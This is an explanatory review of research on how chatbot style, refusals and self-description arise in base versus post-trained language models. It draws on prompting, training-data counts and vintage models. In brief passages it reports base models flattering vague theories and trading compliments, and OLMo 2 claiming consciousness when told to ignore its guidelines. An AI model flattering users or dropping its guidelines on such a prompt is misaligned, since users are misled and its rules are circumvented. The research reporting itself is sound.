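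Style and ability are hard to separate completely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also finds that shifted tokens mainly organise the answer and that most of the change occurs at the first positions. But in one of its examples, beginning the answer with "To find" led the base model to restate the goal and work in steps, which made its answers more accurate as well as tidier. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models is stylistic, but argues that reasoning ability is less superficial than these token counts suggest.

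### Recovering the style with a prompt

If a base model mainly needs the right opening, a prompt should be able to supply it. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that places a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The text describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant and gives three sample questions with answers. Each answer starts by engaging with the question, uses numbered points where they suit it, and ends with a friendly summary. One question is how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer explains the ethical problem and offers constructive advice.

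OpenAI models scored answers to the same 1,000 questions from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity, engagement and safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to its chat version's 4.47. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, higher than its instruction-tuned version's 4.44. Plain sample answers, without URIAL's restyling or description of an assistant, raised Llama 2's average only to 3.18.

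The model's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29, so the prompt brought out something like refusals as well as layout, as selection theories predict. But Lin and colleagues wrote the sample answers to imitate ChatGPT, so the result shows that a base model can extend the style to new questions after three examples, not that it associates the style with AI assistants without any examples.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-question conversations whose answers a model scores out of 10. The table shows four of the paper's nine pairs.

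| Model family | First question: base with URIAL | First question: post-trained | Second question: base with URIAL | Second question: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Averaged over both questions, the post-trained version scored higher than the base model in all nine pairs. Only two base models, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, were ahead on the first question, and Lin and colleagues had used both. The base models had more trouble with the second question, probably because URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. Extending the examples to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the second question from 5.31 to 6.44.

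Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first question, against 7.00 with URIAL. Adding good examples helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the examples themselves. Sample answers without their questions worked almost as well as complete pairs, while questions without answers made the model perform worse than it did with no examples. In Mistral, answers taken from unrelated kinds of task hurt performance most. Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the model what a good answer looks like.

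MT-Bench measures answer quality, so a lower score doesn't mean that the base model failed to sound like an assistant. When Zhao and colleagues used the same small set of good examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, the two methods scored almost the same on the first question, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. Prompting can therefore reproduce much of the assistant style in a single reply, but is less reliable over a conversation.

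### How much comes from the prompt format

Base and post-trained models rarely receive the same input, even in a matched comparison. Anand and colleagues gave the base model a short label, such as "The following is a short story", followed by the human opening. They gave the post-trained model a request in its chat template that described the topic and told it to begin with the first 50 tokens of that opening. They used different prompts because post-trained models often respond to raw text with phrases like "Sure! Here is", while base models handle chat instructions badly. The drawback is that the template and the wording of the request change along with the model.

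As a check, they gave the base and post-trained versions of three models the same raw text. Post-training still raised the detection rate, by 50.7 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 89.9 in Gemma 2 9B. The average difference with Pangram in the main test was 89 points, so the format probably explains a good part of the effect in Llama and Qwen, but it can't explain all of it.

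In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the chat template alone by giving each of five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with and without it. They measured how much repeated answers differed in meaning or topic, and found less variety with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. In one test, a model asked for random news wrote about sport, health and politics without the template, but overwhelmingly about science with it. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant also reduced variety, though less than the full template did.

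One of the five models, Tülu 3 8B, had been trained with SFT but not preference optimisation, so SFT is enough to make a model give narrower answers when the template is present. Yun and colleagues also found that the template made the first few tokens more predictable, which is where Lin and colleagues saw the largest shifts.

A hidden system prompt can have a similar effect. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either a short request to continue a text or ChatGPT's long system prompt, which identifies the model as ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its English writing was closer in style to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own writing with the short prompt. A comparison between two chat products may therefore partly reflect differences in their system prompts.

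### Poor base outputs and contrary results

Base models often repeat themselves or drift off the subject. For the detector test, Anand and colleagues removed broken continuations and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help select coherent ones. They think this makes the test conservative, but it could either widen or narrow the difference in detection rates between base and post-trained models. If a detector flags endless repetition as machine-written, removing it lowers the base model's detection rate and widens the difference. If the detector classifies garbled text as human writing, removing that text raises the base model's rate and narrows the difference.

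The two models also differ in writing quality. In a separate comparison, a Claude judge preferred post-trained continuations to base ones about 94% of the time for fluency and 97% for relevance. Comparing their outputs therefore partly means comparing weaker and stronger writing, and a detector may respond to quality as well as style.

Formatting does not always increase after post-training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares ten essays of about 1,000 words from each version of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced 28 pieces of Markdown formatting (symbols for headings, lists and bold type), while the instruction-tuned model produced five. Ten essays are a small sample, but one possible explanation is that the tuned model had learned to write essays in paragraphs, while the base model was imitating web pages. Post-training may teach a model when to use lists as well as making them more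 common.

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) goes further and argues that post-training does not worsen the stylistic distortion. He measured how often models used 24 features, including headings, bullet points and "delve into", and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a sample of pretraining text. The ratios did not differ significantly between the base and instruction-tuned versions of any of the four models. But the average ratio was higher in the instruction-tuned version of three models, rising from 8 to 105 in OLMo 1B, and slightly lower in that of Llama 3.1 8B. If the average weights all 24 features equally, headings alone account for about 87 of OLMo's 105. A significance test on so few features, with such extreme values, can easily miss a real effect.

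Mahapatra's explanation for the high ratios is still useful. Pretraining text includes novels and forum posts, while people mostly ask models for explanations, which contain more headings whoever writes them, so even a base model could look heavily formatted compared with its corpus. This is a good reason to compare models with human writing of the same kind, as Anand and Reinhart did. But it doesn't explain why the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the baseline rate, more than any tuned model. Chatbot text in its pretraining data is one possible reason.

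### Why two endpoints cannot identify a stage

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model measures the total effect of all the training between them. Suppose lists appear in 10% of the base model's answers and 50% of the finished model's. SFT might have raised the figure to 60% before preference optimisation lowered it, or SFT might have raised it only to 20% and preference optimisation added the rest. The comparison can't distinguish between these cases. It also leaves out any style that a base model such as Olmo 3 picked up in midtraining, because that style is already present in the base model's answers.

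*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' ranking method to models trained for mathematics and reasoning, either with SFT or with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. SFT shifted more tokens, including many connected with formatting, while GRPO made smaller changes, concentrated on mathematical and procedural reasoning. This is what one would expect if SFT teaches a model to copy the surface features of its examples and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. The pattern may not hold for preference training, where judges can also reward surface features.

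Anand and colleagues also looked for the style inside the models. They averaged the internal activity of each base model and of its post-trained version separately, and treated the difference between the two averages as a single direction. When they removed that direction from the post-trained model, detection of the style fell in most of the 11 models, often by a large amount. Removing random directions had little effect. In many models, a substantial part of the detectable style therefore depends on a single direction, although removing it also made the output somewhat less fluent and relevant.

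In Olmo 3 7B Instruct and the final version of Tülu 3 8B, the removal hardly changed detection, even though both had the style: Pangram flagged more than 95% of the text from each. Tülu started from Llama 3.1 8B, and the same procedure worked well on Meta's own post-trained version of that model, so the difference between these two must come from how their developers post-trained them.

In intermediate versions of Tülu, removing the direction reduced detection in all five domains after SFT, but had almost no effect after DPO except on news articles. DPO may have spread the style over several directions, or encoded it in a way that subtracting one direction can't undo. But the procedure mostly failed on Olmo even after SFT, so DPO can't be the full explanation.

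Anand and colleagues conclude that SFT introduces the most stable part of the signature. However, they measured how much of the style a single direction can remove at each stage, not how much style that stage added. A stage could strengthen the style while making it harder to remove. To separate these effects, researchers would need to train several models from one base, changing one ingredient of post-training each time.

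## Assistant behaviour in base models, with and without chatbot text in their training data

Some of the base models that wrote like assistants when prompted with URIAL may have been pretrained on ChatGPT's answers, so their success doesn't show how much of the style a model can learn from human writing alone. Experiments from before ChatGPT avoid this problem, as do experiments on models trained only on text that predates it.

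### A prompted assistant from 2021

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned base models into assistants almost a year before ChatGPT's release. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their training text was mostly filtered web pages and books, with some code and smaller collections such as Stack Exchange answers, film scripts and chat logs from users of Ubuntu, a free operating system. This text included many examples of people helping each other with technical problems, but presumably very few of a capable AI helping people.

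Askell and colleagues began each conversation with a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, before they had designed any tests. The assistant never refused a dangerous request or resisted manipulation in these examples, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. The team also wrote about 50 pairs of responses on harmlessness and checked whether each model favoured the better response in each pair. The prompt improved these results too, and larger models tended to do better with it. Selection theories easily explain these results, because a courteous and competent person in human writing would usually decline to help with a crime.

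The prompted models also produced less abusive text, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had changed the request as well. They gave the unprompted models only the start of a sentence, but asked the prompted models to finish the same sentence in a non-toxic way. Some of the improvement may come from the models following that instruction.

When a prompted model kept generating text after its answer, it typically wrote a reply from the user saying thanks. This resembles Nguyen's later finding that changing the assistant's character also changes how a model predicts the user, except that here a prompt was enough, without fine-tuning.

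The models did none of this by default. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of the human evaluations because such models would rarely have kept to the dialogue or stopped at the end of a turn. The tests covered helpfulness, honesty and harm, but not layout. The prompt supplied the polite tone and presented the speaker as an AI, so the models' main contribution was to extend that character to situations the prompt had not shown.

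### Training the prompt into the weights

A long prompt takes up space in every conversation, so Askell and colleagues trained its effect into the model, a method they called context distillation. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would not have had the same effect. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common and does not start its next piece of text with 64.

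In context distillation, the training loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here *C* is the prompt, *X* is text from a large corpus such as the pretraining data, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*_θ is the model being trained. The KL divergence, written *D*_KL, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when they match. Training pushes the model to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original model makes with it.

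Suppose the original model gives the word "Certainly" a probability of 0.60 with the prompt and 0.10 without it at some point in a text. (These numbers are invented, and all other words count as one alternative.) At the start of training, the loss at this position is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.10) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.90), or about 0.75. It falls to zero once the new model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.60 without the prompt.

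Context distillation trains a model on the base model's own predictions, whereas SFT uses responses that a person or another model wrote. Whatever the distilled model does as an assistant therefore comes from pretraining and the 4,600-word prompt. Distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on many of the tests, and contractors who compared the two preferred the prompted version only about 53% of the time. So a developer in 2021 could build a basic assistant into a model's weights without collecting thousands of example answers or having a chatbot to copy.

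### Refusals before post-training

Some base models refuse many harmful requests, even though refusal seems the assistant habit most likely to come from safety training. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% of them on average. The chat versions of the same models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

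The three models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion and Meta's LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. LLaMA 1 matters most here because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model can learn to refuse without being trained on ChatGPT's refusals.

The wording differed, however. Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma read like those of a chat model, while LLaMA 1 tended to give a short, blunt statement. Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1 used in this test, had been fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT and gave long, moralising explanations. This fits a simple account in which LLaMA 1 learned to refuse from refusals written by people, and the longer style came from chatbot text.

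The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. When they added it to the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, refusals of harmful requests rose above 88%, even when the pattern came from the chat version. Chat training seems to have strengthened something these two models already had. LLaMA 1's base version refused differently. When the researchers added its own pattern, the model often responded that it could not understand the request or was unable to help. The matching pattern from its chat model did not produce this kind of refusal in the same way.

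The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so the 48% mixes human and chatbot ways of refusing and misses refusals worded differently. All the prompts also labelled the next speaker as an assistant, which is itself a cue to respond like one. LLaMA 1 was a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction, and its bluntness could come from that weakness rather than from the date of its training data.

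A better comparison would use models that differ only in how recent their training text is. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable series of monthly checkpoints, with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on web text dated from 2013 to 2024. Researchers could send the same harmful requests to a checkpoint from just before ChatGPT's release and one from two years later. If the later checkpoint's refusals were longer and, unlike the earlier one's, mentioned being an AI, chatbot text would be the likely cause.

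### Instruction data in pretraining

Readers of the refusal experiment objected that the newer models were not base models in the ordinary sense. Alibaba's developers wrote in their Qwen2 report that they had mixed instruction data into pretraining, as with earlier Qwen models. They also used Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Qwen 1.5 came just before Qwen2, so Qwen 1.5's chat-like refusals could easily have been copied from a post-trained model.

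The objection is weaker for Gemma 2. Google reported filtering the pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, which could remove examples of people helping with harmful requests and so make refusal relatively more likely. But filtering would not explain why a base model refuses in the voice of a chatbot, because the model has to learn that voice from some text.

A model can learn to be an assistant by predicting the next token of an assistant's answers, which is also how SFT works. In the discussion, one reader replied that a model given instruction data late in pretraining has still only ever predicted the next token. This is true of the training method, but where the style came from depends on the text the model was trained on.

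Base models are now commonly trained on some chatbot text, as Olmo 3 was during midtraining. If such a model has a high refusal rate or writes a tidy list, we therefore can't conclude that it learned the behaviour from ordinary human writing.

### How much of the web AI now writes

Developers who add no instruction data will still collect chatbot text if they use recent web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used in many pretraining corpora. After correcting for their AI detectors' errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

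Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, report a much lower figure, 10% for July 2026. They used the same main detector but sampled only English pages, reported the share it flagged without correcting for errors, and counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship. The restriction to English doesn't explain the lower figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. It is more likely due to differences in sampling and in how strictly each team classified pages.

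Newly published pages contain far more AI text. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found it on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pew notes, however, that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random sample. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) gives figures from Graphite, a search-marketing company, for English articles and listicles only. By Graphite's count, AI wrote 36% of new ones within a year of ChatGPT's release and has written about half since early 2025.

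These pages also have the tone of chatbots. Bestvater and colleagues found that in pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as frequent. Visokay and colleagues conclude that earlier language models increasingly shape the style of newer ones.

AI-written text can't have had a large effect on the base models in the refusal experiment. Working backwards from the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues, the share of AI text was about 11% in January 2025 and 2% in February 2023. A crawl for Gemma 2, which Google released in June 2024, would therefore have been less than a tenth AI text. Most of that text was probably articles and business pages, in which nobody speaks as an AI. Such pages can teach a model the tone and perhaps the layout of a chatbot's writing, but contain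 little of its framing.

Conversations that users post online contain the framing, though not necessarily much of it. OLMo 2's pretraining corpus includes such transcripts, yet Šekrst found that the standard phrases chatbots use to deny being conscious were almost absent from it, but very common in the small set of fine-tuning examples.

### Asking a recent base model for a chatbot

In 2025, one experimenter asked the base version of DeepSeek V3.1, a large Chinese model, to write conversations with AI assistants that did not yet exist. Each prompt was one line announcing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. The experimenter collected 50 continuations for each name.

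Many continuations were incoherent, and some turned into stories about AI or extracts from research papers. Others imitated a chat product convincingly. When asked how a pendulum works, the invented Claude-5 gave an explanation in nine numbered steps. In one conversation, GPT-5 said that as an AI language model it had no feelings but was there to assist. The base model also reproduced less welcome habits, such as praising vague theories as fascinating. When two AI speakers talked to each other, they kept trying to outdo each other's compliments.

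Some conversations also drew on science fiction. One GPT-5, in a conversation set in 2017, announced that it was conscious, and a Grok-5 acted as a henchman to a bullying ChatGPT. So DeepSeek's base model had learned at least two ideas of how an AI sounds, one from recent products and one from stories. The experimenter sorted the conversations into themes by hand but did not count them, so we don't know which idea was more common.

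A second experimenter gave the same base model a more specific cue, a chat template that OpenAI introduced and DeepSeek's own chat models do not use, and asked how to make a quick buck. The model answered with five numbered headings in bold, each followed by three bullet points, and ended with a warning about scams that began with "Remember". When Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 with its chat version, "Remember" was one of the words that chat training had added, but the model here had nominally received no chat training.

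The second experimenter chose each example from two to ten attempts, mainly to avoid odd formatting, and said that the published ones were representative. One of about 30 responses expressed a violent wish instead. These tests are informal, but they show that a recent base model can produce all three parts of assistant style at once when the prompt clearly refers to a chatbot. They can't show how the model learned to do this, because DeepSeek has not published the pretraining data, which could include conversations from the web, instruction data added by the developers, or both.

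When a prompt doesn't mention AI, recent base models seem to write as human helpers. *The Assistant Axis* found a direction of internal activity that marks the assistant character in post-trained models. It then applied that direction to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models completed sentences in which a speaker described their purpose or character. None of the prompts mentioned AI. According to the paper, the speakers in the completions tended to be helpful human types, and the association with being an AI came later, in post-training. Both models came out after ChatGPT, so training on some chatbot text does not by itself make an AI the default speaker.

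### A model that had never read about chatbots

Models trained only on historical text, called vintage models, are a stricter test than LLaMA 1. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest so far, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Some later text must have got in, since talkie's outputs contain information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, but this text is unlikely to include anything a chatbot wrote.

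Levine and colleagues avoided the usual fine-tuning datasets because these would have taught talkie a modern idea of how a chat assistant should behave. They trained it in three steps instead:

1. SFT on questions and answers that they drew from old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias.
2. DPO on talkie's own responses to synthetic prompts, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
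3. More SFT, on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, to improve its conversational ability.

The base model is therefore a good control, unlike the chat version, which relies on modern models. The programmer Willison (2026) made this point in *Introducing talkie*. Levine and colleagues agree that feedback from an AI judge inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. They give the example of an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, which was "speaking in listicles" after reinforcement learning.

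In the second step, talkie wrote all the responses that Claude compared, so Claude could favour lists only if talkie was already producing some. Cookbooks and household manuals contained numbered steps long before 1931, and SFT had just trained talkie on books of that kind. If Claude then preferred the responses with lists, each round of training would have made lists more common. On this reading, talkie learned the list format from human writing and used it more often because of Claude's preferences, without any chatbot text to copy.

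Other explanations are possible. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, so it may have rewarded clear, complete answers that happened to be lists, rather than the list format itself. The synthetic prompts may have included many requests that call for a list. The detailed account of the training describes the 13-billion-parameter model, so the earlier version may have had different data or a different judge.

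Levine and colleagues also don't report how often either version used lists before and after this step. To show that the judge was responsible, they would need those counts and a repeat of the training using a judge with different preferences. They already have a useful control, a model with the same architecture and amount of training compute as talkie but trained on modern web pages. Putting both models through the same three steps would show how much a modern corpus adds to the final style. So far they have compared the two base models only on benchmarks of knowledge and ability.

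The final version of talkie does not always sound like a modern assistant. When Willison asked it to generate a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle as SVG code, it replied in a plain paragraph that such a picture had been generated in 1860, and described the bird's posture. The reply contained no list, no offer of further help, and no statement that talkie was an AI that couldn't draw. The last omission is unsurprising, since the model's training data contained nothing about such systems.

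### Fine-tuning on historical text alone

TypewriterLM, a newer vintage model, comes closer to removing modern influence from fine-tuning. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained it on text from 1700 to 1913 and used SFT with no preference optimisation (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). The table compares it with three other vintage chat models.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Source of the fine-tuning responses |
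|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | Includes conversations that modern models wrote |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | Modern models |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | Passages from before 1913 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | Old reference works, then chats with Claude |

Luo and colleagues argue that a modern model asked to imitate old prose keeps its own habits of language even when it avoids modern facts. They accepted a response only if every word appeared in the historical source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". One version of TypewriterLM trained on 1,030 examples and a second on 287,860. The smaller set included 15 dialogues from old catechisms and from authors such as Dickens, and 15 from parliamentary debates, in which the "assistant" repeated a politician's speech word for word.

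Some modern influence remained, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples and a language model ranked the candidate pairs. The vocabulary rule also didn't cover layout, so modern preferences about structure could still have affected which examples the team kept.

The smaller set was enough to produce a usable chat model. On 376 prompts that a historical model could reasonably answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's responses over those from GPT-1900 in 46.5% of cases. The version trained on far more examples did slightly worse, at 42.0%. A model can therefore learn to answer questions from human writing more than a century old. The comparison does not show that training on old text works as well as training on modern responses, because TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900.

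The published answers read like a dictionary of the time. TypewriterLM's answer to what "train" means describes a string of coaches or goods wagons that a locomotive pulls at twenty to forty miles an hour. The published part of the answer is ordinary prose, with no greeting. But a definition rarely needs a list, and Luo and colleagues measured historical knowledge and instruction-following, not style. Requests for recipes, travel advice or help with a personal problem would test style better, because modern assistants heavily format their answers to them.

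TypewriterLM is a good starting point for testing the listicle remark because it has never been through preference training. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use vintage base models as judges in place of Claude. If lists became common with a modern judge but not with a vintage one, the modern judge's preference for lists would be the likely cause. If they became common with both, the cause would more likely be something the two set-ups share, such as the prompts or the old manuals.

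## Tracing phrases and habits back to the training data

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search each stage of it for a phrase that a chat model uses. If the developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, researchers can find out when the model began to favour the phrase. Three investigations from 2026 each worked backwards in this way from one habit: statements about being an AI, stories about lighthouse keepers, and metaphors about goblins.

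### Statements about being an AI

Šekrst counted stock phrases in two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and in the SFT and preference data from OLMo 2's post-training. Dolma stands in for the pretraining corpus that OLMo 2 used. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens because the four collections differ so much in size.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
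| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |
| *Size of collection (billion tokens)* | 383 | 2,605 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile. It occurs 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the SFT data, but Dolma is about 4,000 times as large, so the phrase is more than 9,000 times as frequent in the SFT data. The preference column is harder to interpret because Šekrst counted rejected responses as well as preferred ones. A high figure there shows that the phrase was common in the pairs, but it could have been in the rejected responses.

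The relative frequency of ordinary phrases also changes in the SFT data. "I don't have time" is about 96 times as common as "I don't have feelings" in the Pile, and about 125 times as common in Dolma. In the SFT data, "I don't have feelings" is the more common of the two, by 175 to 106. "I don't have access" also becomes more common than "I don't have time", presumably because assistants often explain that they can't open a file or look something up.

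Šekrst then checked whether the models' predictions followed the data by giving them the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and comparing the probabilities of six possible next words, scaled to sum to 1. The test covered 66 pretraining checkpoints, 34 from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 32 from an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion. Šekrst had expected "feelings" to become more likely as OLMo 2 trained on its corpus, which includes chatbot transcripts, but this did not happen. After four trillion tokens, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" had 0.13%, and a further stage of base training made little difference. After SFT, "feelings" had 25%, "access" 24% and "opinions" 30%. DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage changed these figures only slightly.

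The model received plain text at every stage of this test, so the chat template can't explain the jump. The template did matter when Šekrst let the models write freely. The prompts covered ten statements about the model, on topics such as whether it is conscious or has feelings. Each was put in five ways, including as a direct question and as the start of a story about a chatbot. The table shows how OLMo 2's answers changed.

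| Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to itself as an AI, with template | – | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Refers to itself as an AI, plain text | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Answers a direct question with a yes, with template | – | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Answers a direct question with a yes, plain text | 30.0% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 32.4% |

With the template, nearly all of the model's self-description comes from SFT, while DPO halves the share of answers in which the model says yes. Without the template, the model still refers to itself as an AI three to four times as often as the base model did, but it says yes about as often as before. So post-training made a small change that applies to any text and a much larger one that depends on the template.

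DPO's effect was also narrower than the table suggests. When prompted to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, the model claimed to be conscious in 3 of 25 answers after SFT and in 19 of 25 at the end of training. The later stages made such claims less common in reply to an ordinary question but did not remove them.

The base model could already write as a chatbot. Across all its checkpoints, 74% of its statements that it was an AI came in reply to the story prompt. It mentioned an AI in the third person in 29% of its continuations. Pretraining had taught it to describe machines that talk about themselves, and 0.65 billion tokens of SFT were enough to make one of them the default speaker. This fits selection theories well, since the character existed before SFT.

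These models are small, and larger ones learn more from rare text, so a base model with hundreds of billions of parameters might have picked up the phrase from a few hundred occurrences. DeepSeek's much larger base model readily imitated a chatbot when asked to, but its training data is unpublished, so nobody can repeat the count there.

### Where counting stopped working

In another of Šekrst's tests, counts from the training data matched the model's behaviour overall but not in the details. The test compared the probability of sentences such as "I feel anxious today" with that of "You feel anxious today". The base model gave a slightly higher probability to the first kind, and after SFT the model gave a higher probability to the second. The data changed in the same direction, with first-person sentences of this type relatively rarer in the SFT data than in Dolma.

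If the counts explained the change, the model's preferences should have shifted most for the sentences whose frequency changed most. For the seven pairs that Šekrst could check, the correlation was −0.38, when it should have been positive. "I suffer" became more than ten times rarer relative to "Dogs suffer", yet the model's preference for that pair moved in the opposite direction. Seven pairs are too few to show that frequency has no influence, but the averages alone would have made it look like a complete explanation.

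Counts can also mislead when the expected number is tiny. Phrases like "the chatbot said" occur 1,415 times in Dolma and once in the two post-training collections together. These collections are so small that, at Dolma's rate, we would expect only about 0.6 occurrences in them, so the low count doesn't show that developers removed stories about chatbots. Šekrst rightly draws no conclusion from the single occurrence.

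### Elias and the lighthouse

A phrase such as "as an AI language model" is easy to trace because it is much more common in one part of the data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, studied a habit with no such obvious source. They asked each of four models for a story 5,000 times, using five plain requests such as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3.

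Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. These were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. More than half of the stories had a lighthouse in them. Gemini mostly used the name Elias, GPT-5.4-Mini used Mara and Olmo used Elara. Claude rarely used any of the three names but mentioned lighthouses more often than the other models did.

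Only Olmo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno searched that data and 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. The next table compares these texts with the stories Olmo wrote, which make up a quarter of the sample. Figures are occurrences per million words.

| Word | Novels | Olmo pretraining fiction | Olmo post-training fiction | Olmo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
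| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

Of the sources, post-training fiction has the highest rates of the two names, but Olmo uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as that fiction does, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often. "Conductor" is one of the 11 words because other models use it, but Olmo uses it less often than its training data does.

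In total, Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo's post-training data, of which only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share differed between stages:

| Stage | Stories | With any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(The counts by stage add up to 3,010, slightly below the overall figure.) The words are therefore associated with preference data in the sense that a larger share of the stories there contain them, but SFT still supplied about 70% of the stories that contained them. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency alone can't explain why Olmo writes this way. They suggest that alignment training may have steered the model towards harmless stories, because much of the other fiction was fan fiction or had adult content, but they leave testing this to later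 work.

The association is also weaker evidence about preference training than it appears, because Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the preferred response in each DPO pair. If 8% of the rejected stories also had a lighthouse or an Elias, the pairs wouldn't train the model to favour either. A useful count would compare the preferred and rejected responses. At the reinforcement learning stage, Olmo trains mainly on its own answers, so a story in that dataset, unlike an SFT response, isn't an example to copy.

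Frequency might explain more of the habit if researchers measured it only among stories written for open-ended requests. The experiment's requests named no subject, but most people who ask a chatbot for a story say what it should be about, and a request for fan fiction about a named cartoon character leaves little room for a character called Elias. If 4,000 of the post-training stories answered a request with no subject and 2,000 of those contained one of the 11 words (these numbers are invented), the words would appear in half of the relevant examples, even though those stories made up only 2.5% of the total. Hamilton and Mimno did sort the stories by topic, and found the lighthouse ones spread across many topics and most concentrated in generic fiction, where they were still not dominant. But they used only ten topics and grouped stories by content rather than by how open the request was.

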